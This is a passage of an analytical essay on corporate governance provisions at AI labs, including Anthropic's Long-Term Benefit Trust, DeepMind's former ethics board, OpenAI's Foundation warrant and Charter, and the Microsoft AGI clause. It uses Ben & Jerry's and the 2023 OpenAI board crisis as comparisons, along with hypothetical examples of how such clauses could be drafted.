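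A warrant is a sensible way to answer that complaint, since it pays out only in the very successful future that the nonprofit was giving up. Whether this one is adequate depends on its size. To go from 26% to 50%, the Foundation would need new shares equal to 48% of those already issued. A warrant for 2% would barely change the Foundation's percentage, though it might seem "significant" at a company worth $5 trillion because the shares would be worth about $100 billion.

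Unlike the rival labs in OpenAI's Charter, the Foundation holds a legal right and could sue if the company refused to issue the shares. But the two boards overlapped when OpenAI created the warrant, and OpenAI planned to move only a second Foundation director off the company's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards would decide whether one organisation should sue the other. The contract could avoid this by having an independent appraiser calculate the share price and requiring the company to issue the shares automatically. If OpenAI is a listed company by 2040, the share price will at least be public.

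### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, the founders wanted some protection from their new owner. Press reports at the time described an ethics board that would write rules for how Google could use DeepMind's technology. That board would have had work to do from the start, so it needed no trigger.

The Economist's magazine 1843 later published a profile that described a stronger arrangement. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale that stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The profile attributed its account to a person familiar with the contract, and neither company appears to have published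 the text.

The trigger was the creation of AGI, but it is not publicly known how AGI would be defined or who would decide that it existed. If the board decided, it could activate its own power. If Google decided, it could keep control by saying that each new system fell short of AGI.

Futurism, which also relies on the profile, adds that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. If so, the arrangement was more like a seller keeping control of part of what it had sold than like independent oversight. It might still have been worthwhile, because the founders may have cared more about safety than Google did, but a board of this kind can't check the founders themselves.

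A company that owns its contract partner can also get the contract cancelled. Suppose Dunmore buys all of Larkspur, and the two companies sign an agreement giving a five-person panel control of any model that passes the engineering test. As the owner, Dunmore appoints Larkspur's directors. A year later, it asks them to cancel the agreement, and they do. The panel members lose their power and, because they never signed the contract, probably can't sue. They would be in a stronger position if they had signed it, had their own money for lawyers, and held one of the keys needed to run the model.

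It isn't known whether the DeepMind agreement had protections like these, or how it ended. Google hasn't announced that the ethics board ever took control of a system, or that the agreement has lapsed. By 2025, Google DeepMind had an AGI Safety Council led by another co-founder, Shane Legg (Google DeepMind, 2025), but no public evidence shows that this council inherited the ethics board's powers.

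### Who could enforce each consequence

| Provision | What would change | Who could enforce it | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Class T stock | Votes | The Trust, as a stockholder | The Trust gained the right to elect a majority |
| The AGI clause | Access and money | OpenAI and Microsoft | The companies removed it |
| Amazon's commitment | Money | OpenAI and Amazon | Amazon paid without a known trigger |
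| The Foundation's warrant | Money | The Foundation | Probably nothing due before 2040 |
| The Charter's promise | A duty to act | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI | No known use |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Oversight | Unknown | No known use |

A payment is the easiest consequence to enforce, because a judge can order one company to pay another a stated sum. Amazon and OpenAI made enforcement easier still by agreeing that either could ask a court to order the other to perform. Amazon's parent company also guaranteed the payment in case the subsidiary that signed the contract couldn't make it.

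Votes are also fairly secure, because Delaware's Court of Chancery has a fast procedure for deciding who a company's directors are, and once the right people are on the board they can act without going back to court. Access is harder to take away than to grant, because a former licensee's engineers will still know how the model works even if a court forbids the licensee to use it.

If the trigger creates a duty to act, a judge may have to supervise months of reluctant cooperation. Oversight by a panel works only if the panel learns of a dangerous release in time to stop it, so the panel needs a right to information before the trigger as well as a veto after it.

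None of these provisions clearly lets the public enforce it. Amazon's contract expressly limits enforcement to the parties and their successors, which is normal in a financing agreement. The lack of public enforcement is more serious in OpenAI's Charter, because the promise to stop competing was supposed to protect everyone.

One solution is to make the company forfeit money if it breaches the duty. Larkspur could place $500 million with an independent bank, which would pay it to a named safety institute if Larkspur trained a larger model during the six-month pause. The institute would then have a strong incentive to watch closely and sue. But if a six-month lead over its competitors is worth $2 billion to Larkspur, it will train the model and give up the $500 million. A much larger sum might not be enforceable, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment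 rather than a fair estimate of the harm.

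## Checking how much power the holder gained

A right to elect directors gives its holder little power until those directors are on the board and can win a vote. Anthropic's Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but by October 2026 the directors it elected had been a majority for little more than a month.

### Seats the Trust filled

The table compares the seats the Trust could fill with the number of its directors who were serving.

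| Date | What happened | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust directors serving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | The first seat was due | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joined | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The Trust's right grew | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust's right grew | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joined | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | The board grew and Chris Liddell joined | 4 of 7 | 3 |
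| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joined | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigned | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Anthropic (2026) said in a January announcement that the Trust had appointed Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, a former White House official, so loops inferred by elimination that he holds a Trust seat. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the Trust's fourth director.

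Kreps left about five weeks later, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and neither Anthropic nor the Trust appears to have announced a successor by early December.

The trustees may not have been able to fill every seat as soon as they had the right to. In 2024 the board consisted of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Kreps and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected. Hastings took the fifth seat. To add a third director, the Trust would then have needed one of the three directors it had not chosen to leave, or a larger board, which Anthropic created only in 2026. A drafter can avoid this problem by specifying whose seat ends when the holder's right begins.

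That explains at most the delay after Hastings joined. From November 2024 to May 2025, the Trust had the right to fill three seats but had filled only one, even though the fifth seat was empty.

### Vacancies among the trustees

The Trust has also been short of trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that the remaining trustees would elect replacements "in due course".

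The next trustee, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined while Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left, which reduced the number of trustees from four to three. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026). In a Chinese report on the appointment, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, 杨 noted that Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee.

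Instead, Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs filled one of the two open places in October, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. He joined Bernanke, Fontaine and the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah. The fifth place still appears to be open, and according to the public record, the Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left.

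These vacancies concentrate power. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's board between August and October 2026, just after investors valued the company at $965 billion.

Cuéllar's move also exposed a gap in the rule that trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, because the rule didn't stop him from taking a job there. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, and in January he was planning to return to Stanford. But a future trustee who hoped for a similar job might hesitate to oppose the people who could offer it. A two-year ban on working for the company would reduce this risk, though it might also make trustees harder to recruit.

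### Counting the votes

Kreps's empty seat mattered because of a tie-breaking rule in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. A chief executive who is also a director gets a second vote when the board is tied, unless he has a conflict of interest. According to loops, the certificate still included this casting vote after the September 2026 amendment.

Suppose the founders propose giving a business partner a copy of a powerful model. The Trust's directors oppose the plan, and the other three directors support it. If all four Trust seats are full, the board rejects the plan by 4 to 3. If one of those seats is empty, the vote is 3 to 3, so Dario Amodei casts a second vote to break the tie and the plan passes.

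Without the casting vote, the tie would have defeated the proposal. The rule therefore takes away even the Trust directors' ability to block a proposal, when one of their seats is empty and the other directors vote together.

A vote to dismiss the chief executive would work differently, because he would presumably have a conflict of interest and lose his second vote. The motion would tie and fail if he could still cast his ordinary vote, but it would pass by 3 to 2 if he had to abstain.

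The Trust's three directors might have one crude defence, which is to stay away from board meetings. By default, Delaware law requires directors holding a majority of a board's total seats to be present, which means four of seven. Unless Anthropic's bylaws allow a smaller number, the three could stop the others from holding a valid meeting. But this would also stop ordinary business, and directors who did it for long could breach their duties to the company.

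The March 2025 certificate contained another obstacle, which wasn't in the 2023 version. For matters listed in a separate Investors' Rights Agreement, the board could need approval from either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. Three of five directors is only 60%, so even a Trust with all its seats filled would have fallen just short.

The table shows what happens when the Trust's directors make a proposal and everyone else opposes it.

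| Board | Votes in favour | Ordinary matter | Matter under the 61% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five seats, all full | 3 of 5 (60%) | Passes | Fails |
| Seven seats, all full | 4 of 7 (57%) | Passes | Fails |
| Seven seats, one Trust seat empty | 3 of 6 (50%) | Tie, which the chief executive breaks | Fails |

The list of matters was private at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the 61% rule covered decisions such as dismissing the chief executive or only financial decisions that investors commonly protect. According to loops, the certificate no longer contained the rule by September 2026, but the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers. Removing a restriction from one document does not help the holder if another document contains it.

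Anthropic had to amend its certificate again to create the founders' Class F share, so anyone assessing the Trust today should check whether the casting vote still exists after the listing. The share also lets the founders fill the other three seats, so those directors are more likely to unite against the Trust's directors than when investors chose one of the three.

One of the Trust's four directors needs an additional approval, so whoever gives it could keep the Trust at three directors by rejecting its candidates. If the casting vote also remained in effect, the founders' side would win every tie until a candidate was approved.

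A drafter could suspend the casting vote whenever one of the holder's seats is empty. The drafter could instead let the holder's remaining directors cast the missing vote, since Delaware allows a certificate to give some directors more votes than others. This would protect the holder after a director resigns unexpectedly, but it would also reduce the pressure to find a replacement.

### Notice and information

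Under the Anthropic filing of 17 November, the Trust's stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Before a major transfer of shares or of a sufficiently capable model, the Trust's only known right was to be warned, and the trustees could then try to stop the transfer through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, however, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions.

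A warning is therefore much more useful when the Trust has a majority. Suppose Anthropic notifies the Trust on Monday that it will transfer a model the following Monday. If four Trust directors are serving, they can call a meeting and vote against the transfer. If only three are serving, the trustees have a week to find, vet and elect a fourth, and they may also need someone else's approval. A list of candidates who have already agreed to serve would make this much easier.

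According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, without waiting for a transaction. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information, or if the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than any benefit to the Trust.

The cost exception looks narrow, since few requests would be that expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. The exception for customer information could matter more. If trustees wanted to know how a government agency was using a Claude model, Anthropic might be able to withhold the most useful records. A better exception would let the company remove customers' names but require it to describe the use and any harm.

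The directors the trustees chose can get information separately, because Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their job. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL. They may well learn more about a dangerous model than the trustees do.

### Is the Trust weak?

For three years, the main criticism was that nobody outside Anthropic could read the agreements behind the Trust. Some critics also took the secrecy as evidence that the terms were weak, arguing that Anthropic would have gained from publishing strong ones. This inference is weak because companies often keep such documents private out of habit or legal caution.

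The S-1 exhibits have since answered much of this criticism. The Voting Agreement, which loops thought might require the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, may be an important exception. If it does and is still in force, the Trust controls fewer seats than the certificate suggests.

The trustees' expertise is a more current problem. Anthropic's November filing still said the Trust was intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust's four known members are a global health executive, a national security specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist. Since Christiano left, no trustee appears to have had a career in technical AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

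The rules on independence may be part of the cause. Many people who understand AI safety work for an AI company, own shares in one, or advise a government that regulates these companies. Christiano left for that kind of government job. A longer list of disqualifying conflicts makes trustees more independent but excludes more of the people who could recognise a dangerous model.

Defenders reply that the trustees don't need to evaluate models. Anthropic's January announcement describes their role as selecting directors and advising the company, and Morley and colleagues call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". A hospital's trustees can choose a good chief executive without knowing how to perform surgery. Narasimhan's experience is also relevant, since a drug company must test its products for safety before selling them.

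This reply is fair to trustees who leave technical decisions to others, but someone still has to understand the technology. None of the three Trust directors serving in October was an AI safety researcher either. The Trust could improve this by giving Kreps's seat to an AI safety researcher.

The reply is less convincing about the slow appointments. If the Trust's main job is to choose directors, a long vacancy is a failure. Anthropic created the Trust for extreme events, and a director elected during a crisis would have to make difficult decisions before getting to know the company. This weakens any argument that the trustees were right to take their time because they could fill the seats if they came into dispute with the founders.

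The Trust appears to have some influence beyond appointments. Hastings is the board's lead independent director, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust. An annual commentary gives the trustees a public place to object, though Anthropic publishes the report and chooses the goals it measures itself against. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts are concerned that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

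Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. A very high takeover offer could be such a test. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have more freedom to refuse an offer, and the Trust can choose directors who are willing to do so.

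The appointment record is good evidence that the Trust has been slow to use its power, but it can't show whether the Trust's directors would vote against the founders. No public dispute has yet tested that.

### When OpenAI's board lost

A board can lose a dispute even after winning the vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had almost complete legal control of the company. It governed a nonprofit with no stockholders and chose its own members, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it.

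Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were two of the six directors. The other four, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many employees also had money at stake, since investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

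Microsoft's job offers made the threat credible, and its licence to OpenAI's technology would have let it continue much of the work with the same people. The directors would have kept control of a company with few staff. They gave in after four days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay on the new board.

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make people work for his replacement. No court or stockholder overruled them, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, according to OpenAI's summary.

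The Trust's directors could face the same problem if they dismissed Dario Amodei. Anthropic's founders left one AI company together in 2020, its employees could easily find work elsewhere, and the company depends on Amazon and Google for computing power. But one failed dismissal doesn't show that employees would revolt against every decision. Perhaps few would resign if the directors delayed a model by six months, especially if the directors could show employees evidence that the model was dangerous.

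OpenAI's board was also badly prepared. It named two interim chief executives in three days and never gave its staff a persuasive explanation. A board with a successor ready and a detailed account of its reasons might have kept enough staff to succeed. The directors still won some concessions, since Altman initially returned without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation.

The Trust has one advantage over OpenAI's old board. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so employees and investors had only one small group to pressure. At Anthropic, if the directors the Trust elected gave in, the trustees could replace them. The employees would have to win over the trustees too, or persuade enough stockholders to override them.

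## Deciding who can amend or cancel the provision

The provision's amendment rule determines whether stockholders can override the trustees. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional lab, gives a trust the right to elect most of its board, but a simple majority of stockholders can cancel that right. The trust then controls the board only as long as stockholders like the results. If nobody can cancel the right, Larkspur would have no way to fix a drafting mistake in the clause or to stop the trustees from choosing bad directors for decades.

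### Three ways to change the Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid both problems by making the Trust easy to change at first and harder to change later. According to Morley and colleagues, there are three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
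- A supermajority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees' consent.

While the Trust was new, the quickest way to fix a drafting mistake was for the trustees and directors to agree on an amendment. This arrangement had to end once the Trust could elect a majority of the directors, because the trustees could otherwise have expanded their own power by agreeing with directors they had chosen. It presumably ended in November 2024, when the Trust became able to elect a majority.

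Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The supermajority needed to use it grows over time because, they explain, Anthropic would gain experience of how the Trust worked and more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment.

The argument about technology is sound, but Anthropic made the Trust harder to change before anyone could see how it would use a board majority. The higher threshold for changing it took effect in November 2025, five months before the Trust's directors first made up a majority in April 2026. A drafter could avoid this by raising the threshold a fixed time after the holder has filled its seats, instead of after it gains the right to fill them.

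Anthropic's lawyers applied the same amendment process to the certificate of incorporation, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. Otherwise the Trust's opponents could have looked for whichever document was easiest to change.

### The thresholds in the certificate

Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's part of the certificate either by a single vote or by separate votes of three groups. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the required percentages, which applied until the company listed its shares.

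| Method | Who votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single vote | All voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Group votes (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

Preferred stock is what investors usually buy in private funding rounds. Most of the thresholds rose in November 2025, but the Series A threshold became slightly easier to meet because exactly half of the shares was now enough.

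Neither method counted non-voting shares or the Trust's own stock. Employees' voting shares counted in the single vote but not in the group votes, so the founders and investors could have approved a change that every employee opposed.

The change also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, so any two can block it. The Trust elects four, so it should be very hard to weaken the Trust against its wishes by amending the certificate.

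This protection depends on who the Trust's directors are. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a paper by two Harvard legal scholars, assigns the seats differently from loops, listing Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors and Chris Liddell as elected by common stockholders. Even if this is right, the Trust has had at least two directors who aren't founders since May 2025, which is enough to block an amendment.

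From May 2024 to May 2025, the board had four members, and the Trust had chosen only one of them. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board, so if the rule counts serving directors instead of seats, they could have met the board requirement by themselves. An empty seat can therefore weaken a holder's protection against amendment as well as its vote on ordinary business.

The certificate also stopped the company from outvoting the Trust by adding directors. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic needed the Trust's consent to change the size of the board unless the Trust elected at least half of the new directors. When the board grew from five seats to seven, the Trust received one of the two new seats, exactly the required half. If the board kept growing this way, the Trust would go from four of seven seats to five of nine and always keep a majority of one.

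### How large a block can veto

Under an 85% threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block an override. How much of the company that person needs to own depends on which shares can vote.

Suppose Larkspur has 1,000 shares. The founders own 140, its cloud partner Dunmore owns 300, and other investors own 560. Everyone except the founders wants to abolish the trust.

| | Dunmore can't vote | Dunmore can vote |
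| --- | --- | --- |
| Total votes | 700 | 1,000 |
| Founders' share of the votes | 20% | 14% |
| Votes against the trust | 560 | 860 |
| Needed at 75% | 525 | 750 |
| Needed at 85% | 595 | 850 |
| Smallest block that can veto at 75% | 176 | 251 |
| Smallest block that can veto at 85% | 106 | 151 |

If Dunmore can't vote, the other investors' 560 votes are enough at 75% but not at 85%, so the higher threshold gives the founders a veto. If Dunmore can vote, the founders lose at either threshold. Excluding the non-voting shares from the count lets 106 shares, less than 11% of the company, protect the trust.

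The founders could also lose their veto without any amendment. If Dunmore's shares gained votes when it sold them, as Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally do, a sale would cut the founders' share of the votes to 14%. A drafter should calculate who would have a veto after likely share sales and funding rounds, as well as at signing.

Anthropic's founders probably had a veto of this kind before the listing. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or about 13% in total. That would be more than 15% of the votes if about a seventh of the stock was non-voting, and Amazon and Google together probably held at least that much non-voting stock. Founders with more than a quarter of the founders' shares could also block the group votes. So investors probably couldn't have used the override against united founders, although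 it is often described as the investors' power.

### Does the certificate allow an override?

People who have read Anthropic's certificate disagree about whether it lets stockholders override the Trust. One reader of the March 2025 version thought the 85% vote, or the three group votes, would be enough. loops, who read the September 2026 version, found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust.

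The disagreement is mostly about what the stockholder vote thresholds are for. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares requires both a stockholder vote that meets the threshold and the Trust's consent. Amending the Trust's part of the certificate requires both a stockholder vote that meets the threshold and approval from 75% of the board. The stockholders' vote is necessary but not sufficient, as it is for most changes to a Delaware certificate.

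The June 2024 post that quotes the thresholds also describes two clauses that together might leave the stockholders' failsafe with no effect. One seemed to keep the Trust's stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it, and the other seemed to prevent Anthropic from weakening the Trust while that stock existed. The post says this reading "seems crazy" and is probably a misunderstanding.

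The Trust Agreement probably resolves the contradiction. It is separate from the certificate, so its own terms can let stockholders amend it without the board. A large enough supermajority could use that power to replace the trustees. The new trustees could then remove the directors the Trust had elected and give any consent the certificate requires, without breaking the certificate's rules.

This explanation fits both Morley and colleagues' description of the failsafe and loops's reading of the certificate. It is less certain that the Trust Agreement used the same percentages as the certificate. Morley and colleagues describe a single process for all the documents, which suggests the percentages were the same. But Fried and Reiter, who had read a 2026 version of the certificate, still call the supermajority "unspecified".

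Stockholders with a right to override also need a way to call the vote. If only the board can call a special meeting of stockholders, the Trust's directors could refuse to hold one. A drafter should let a stated percentage of stockholders call the meeting.

Stockholders who can't reach the supermajority may still be able to use their right to enforce the Trust's purpose. That purpose includes pursuing profit as well as the public benefit, so they could argue in court that the trustees had neglected profit. According to the June 2024 post, powers in the Trust Agreement, especially this enforcement right, would probably matter more than the certificate's thresholds.

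### After the listing

The old thresholds couldn't have stayed the same after the listing. Preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company lists, so Anthropic could no longer hold separate votes of the Series A and the other preferred shares. If Anthropic had kept an 85% threshold based on the general vote, the founders, with 50.1% of that vote, could have blocked any override, or passed one with the support of about 70% of the Class A votes.

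If the founders can now overrule the Trust with the employees' support, as Mowshowitz concludes, the employees' votes probably come from their Class E stock. Stock without economic rights would have little purpose unless it gave employees a say in a few important decisions, and changing the Trust is an obvious candidate. The certificate and trust agreement filed with the S-1 are a better source for the exact vote now required to change the Trust than the figures published in 2024 and 2025.

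If Mowshowitz is right, the listing made the Trust safer from outside investors. A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to release models faster could buy a large stake, but it couldn't remove the trustees without the founders' support. However, the Trust is also supposed to check the founders. They would need the employees' support to remove the trustees, and OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to side with the trustees, since many joined a company that presents safety as its purpose, but nobody has tested this.

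The Trust's own directors may have approved this change. If the amendment that created the founders' share also changed the Trust's part of the certificate, and the 75% rule still applied, five of the six serving directors had to vote for it. According to loops's list of seats, at least two of those five would have been the Trust's directors.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that investors should be able to remove "self-appointed mission guardians", such as Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money, but Fried and Reiter think they can also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for supporting progressive causes.

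When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to fill only two of the eleven seats on the subsidiary's board. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove a director from their group. They were responsible for the social mission and for protecting the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

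For about two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. Then in July 2021, the independent directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. They objected to sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so the licensee couldn't stop selling there and keep selling in Israel.

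Unilever opposed the decision but suffered much of the backlash. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled that lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end those sales had helped to make them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission.

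The cost to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period, but note that it published disappointing results around the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months, when even more unrelated news could have affected the price. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes his paper with Reiter discusses.

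*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead blames the unchecked power of a parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. On this view, the independent directors failed because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. The facts support both accounts, since the directors had enough power to start the dispute but not enough to win it. A drafter who gives a holder the right to make a decision should also stop the other side from undoing that decision through a sale or licence.

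In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year term limit counted time already served, so it disqualified the chair and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 former directors asked for permission to challenge the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter classify these directors as "fully insulated", meaning that investors could not remove them. The bylaw changes make that doubtful because, if they were lawful, the owner had a way to remove the directors, though neither side had used it in 25 years. Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation protected the nine seats, but the owner targeted them through the bylaws. Anthropic's single amendment process was meant to prevent this weakness.

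### The case for a kill switch

The other failure in Fried and Reiter's paper is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, at least partly over safety concerns, according to the press reports the paper relies on. After he returned, some of the researchers most concerned about safety left and started competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may well have made OpenAI less safe.

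Anthropic, the third company, hasn't had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter call the stockholders' power to override the Trust a "kill switch" and think it makes a crisis much less likely. Even if investors never use this power, trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that most investors strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that the guardians could still push the company in a certain direction, but couldn't go too far.

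Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, because investors would be in danger too and might fear public criticism or government intervention. The switch would mainly protect investors from trustees who were acting unreasonably.

One objection is that this power defeats the purpose of the Trust, because the extreme events for which Anthropic created the Trust are also the ones in which investors have the most money at stake and the strongest reason to intervene. Fried and Reiter partly agree, acknowledging that the switch reduces the trustees' power to carry out their mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

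The disagreement is about what happens when the danger is uncertain. Suppose Larkspur's trustees think a new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and its investors think the chance is 0.1%. A year's delay would cost $20 billion. The investors would think the trustees were being unreasonable, not that they themselves were gambling with humanity, and this is exactly when Fried and Reiter expect them to use the switch. Trustees who foresee this may never propose the delay, and nobody outside the company would know that the threat had changed their minds.

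A high threshold reduces this problem, because a small group of investors who share the trustees' concern can block an override. It also makes the switch less useful against bad trustees. Fried and Reiter's argument is therefore strongest when many unconnected investors would have to agree, and weaker when the switch is controlled by a few people whom the trustees may need to restrain, as has apparently been the case at Anthropic since its listing. The Class F share increased the founders' ability to block an override, although Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a listing would probably dilute it.

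### What three cases can show

Fried and Reiter describe these three companies as the only ones with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, although bodies with a social purpose control both. The Hershey trust funds a school from the chocolate company's profits, so its trustees want what other investors want. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves only three cases.

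Two failures show that guardians can harm both investors and their own mission, but they don't show how often this happens or that a kill switch prevents it. Only one company has had a switch, and that company differs from the others in many ways. Fried and Reiter list several other possible reasons for Anthropic's calm record, including its age and the people in charge, and say they don't know which is correct. They are still confident that the switch makes a crisis substantially less likely.

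That confidence rests on reasoning about incentives, not on Anthropic's record. The Trust's directors had been a majority for only a few weeks when the paper appeared, so they had had little time to cause trouble. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without a public break. Anthropic's Trust, created in 2023, would have to go without one until 2044 to match that.

It is also unclear whether a switch would have helped the two companies that failed. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so it alone would have decided any stockholder vote, leaving the independent directors unprotected. At OpenAI, employees and investors reversed the board's decision within days with no formal power to do so. A legal switch might have made the reversal quicker and less damaging, but the threat of one might also have stopped the directors from acting at all.

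### Giving an outsider a veto

OpenAI's history suggests that requiring the consent of someone with no stake in the company can also protect a provision. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. According to Fried and Reiter, the final terms let the nonprofit appoint every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the nonprofit can immediately choose the replacements.

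The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI when management wanted to end it. No one is known to have done the same for Anthropic's Trust. But this protection isn't permanent. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the terms. Officials also have limited time and staff, and their successors may have different priorities. The attorneys general have this authority only because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so an ordinary company can't simply adopt the same arrangement.

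Larkspur could get some of the same benefit from a delay. Its stockholders could remove the trustees with 80% of the votes, but only by voting twice, six months apart, and after the trustees had published their reasons for the disputed decision. Directors could then hold back a dangerous model for at least six months, and investors would have time to look at the evidence before the second vote. But investors would be taking a risk, because a second vote six months later would not help them in a crisis as fast as OpenAI's.

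## How OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite the AGI clause whenever they both wanted to, because no outsider had to approve the changes. Their October 2025 agreement reduced the consequences of a finding of AGI, and their April 2026 amendment apparently removed AGI from the deal.

### What each side needed in 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to restructure. Investors including SoftBank and Thrive had promised money on the condition that OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a company with ordinary shares (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). OpenAI and Microsoft also had to agree on how much of the new company Microsoft would get in place of its capped share of profits.

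Microsoft, by contrast, worried about losing access to OpenAI's technology. It had very broad rights to that technology until AGI and only limited access afterwards, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). It had also reportedly agreed not to build AGI itself before 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. That restriction would leave it badly placed if its access suddenly ended.

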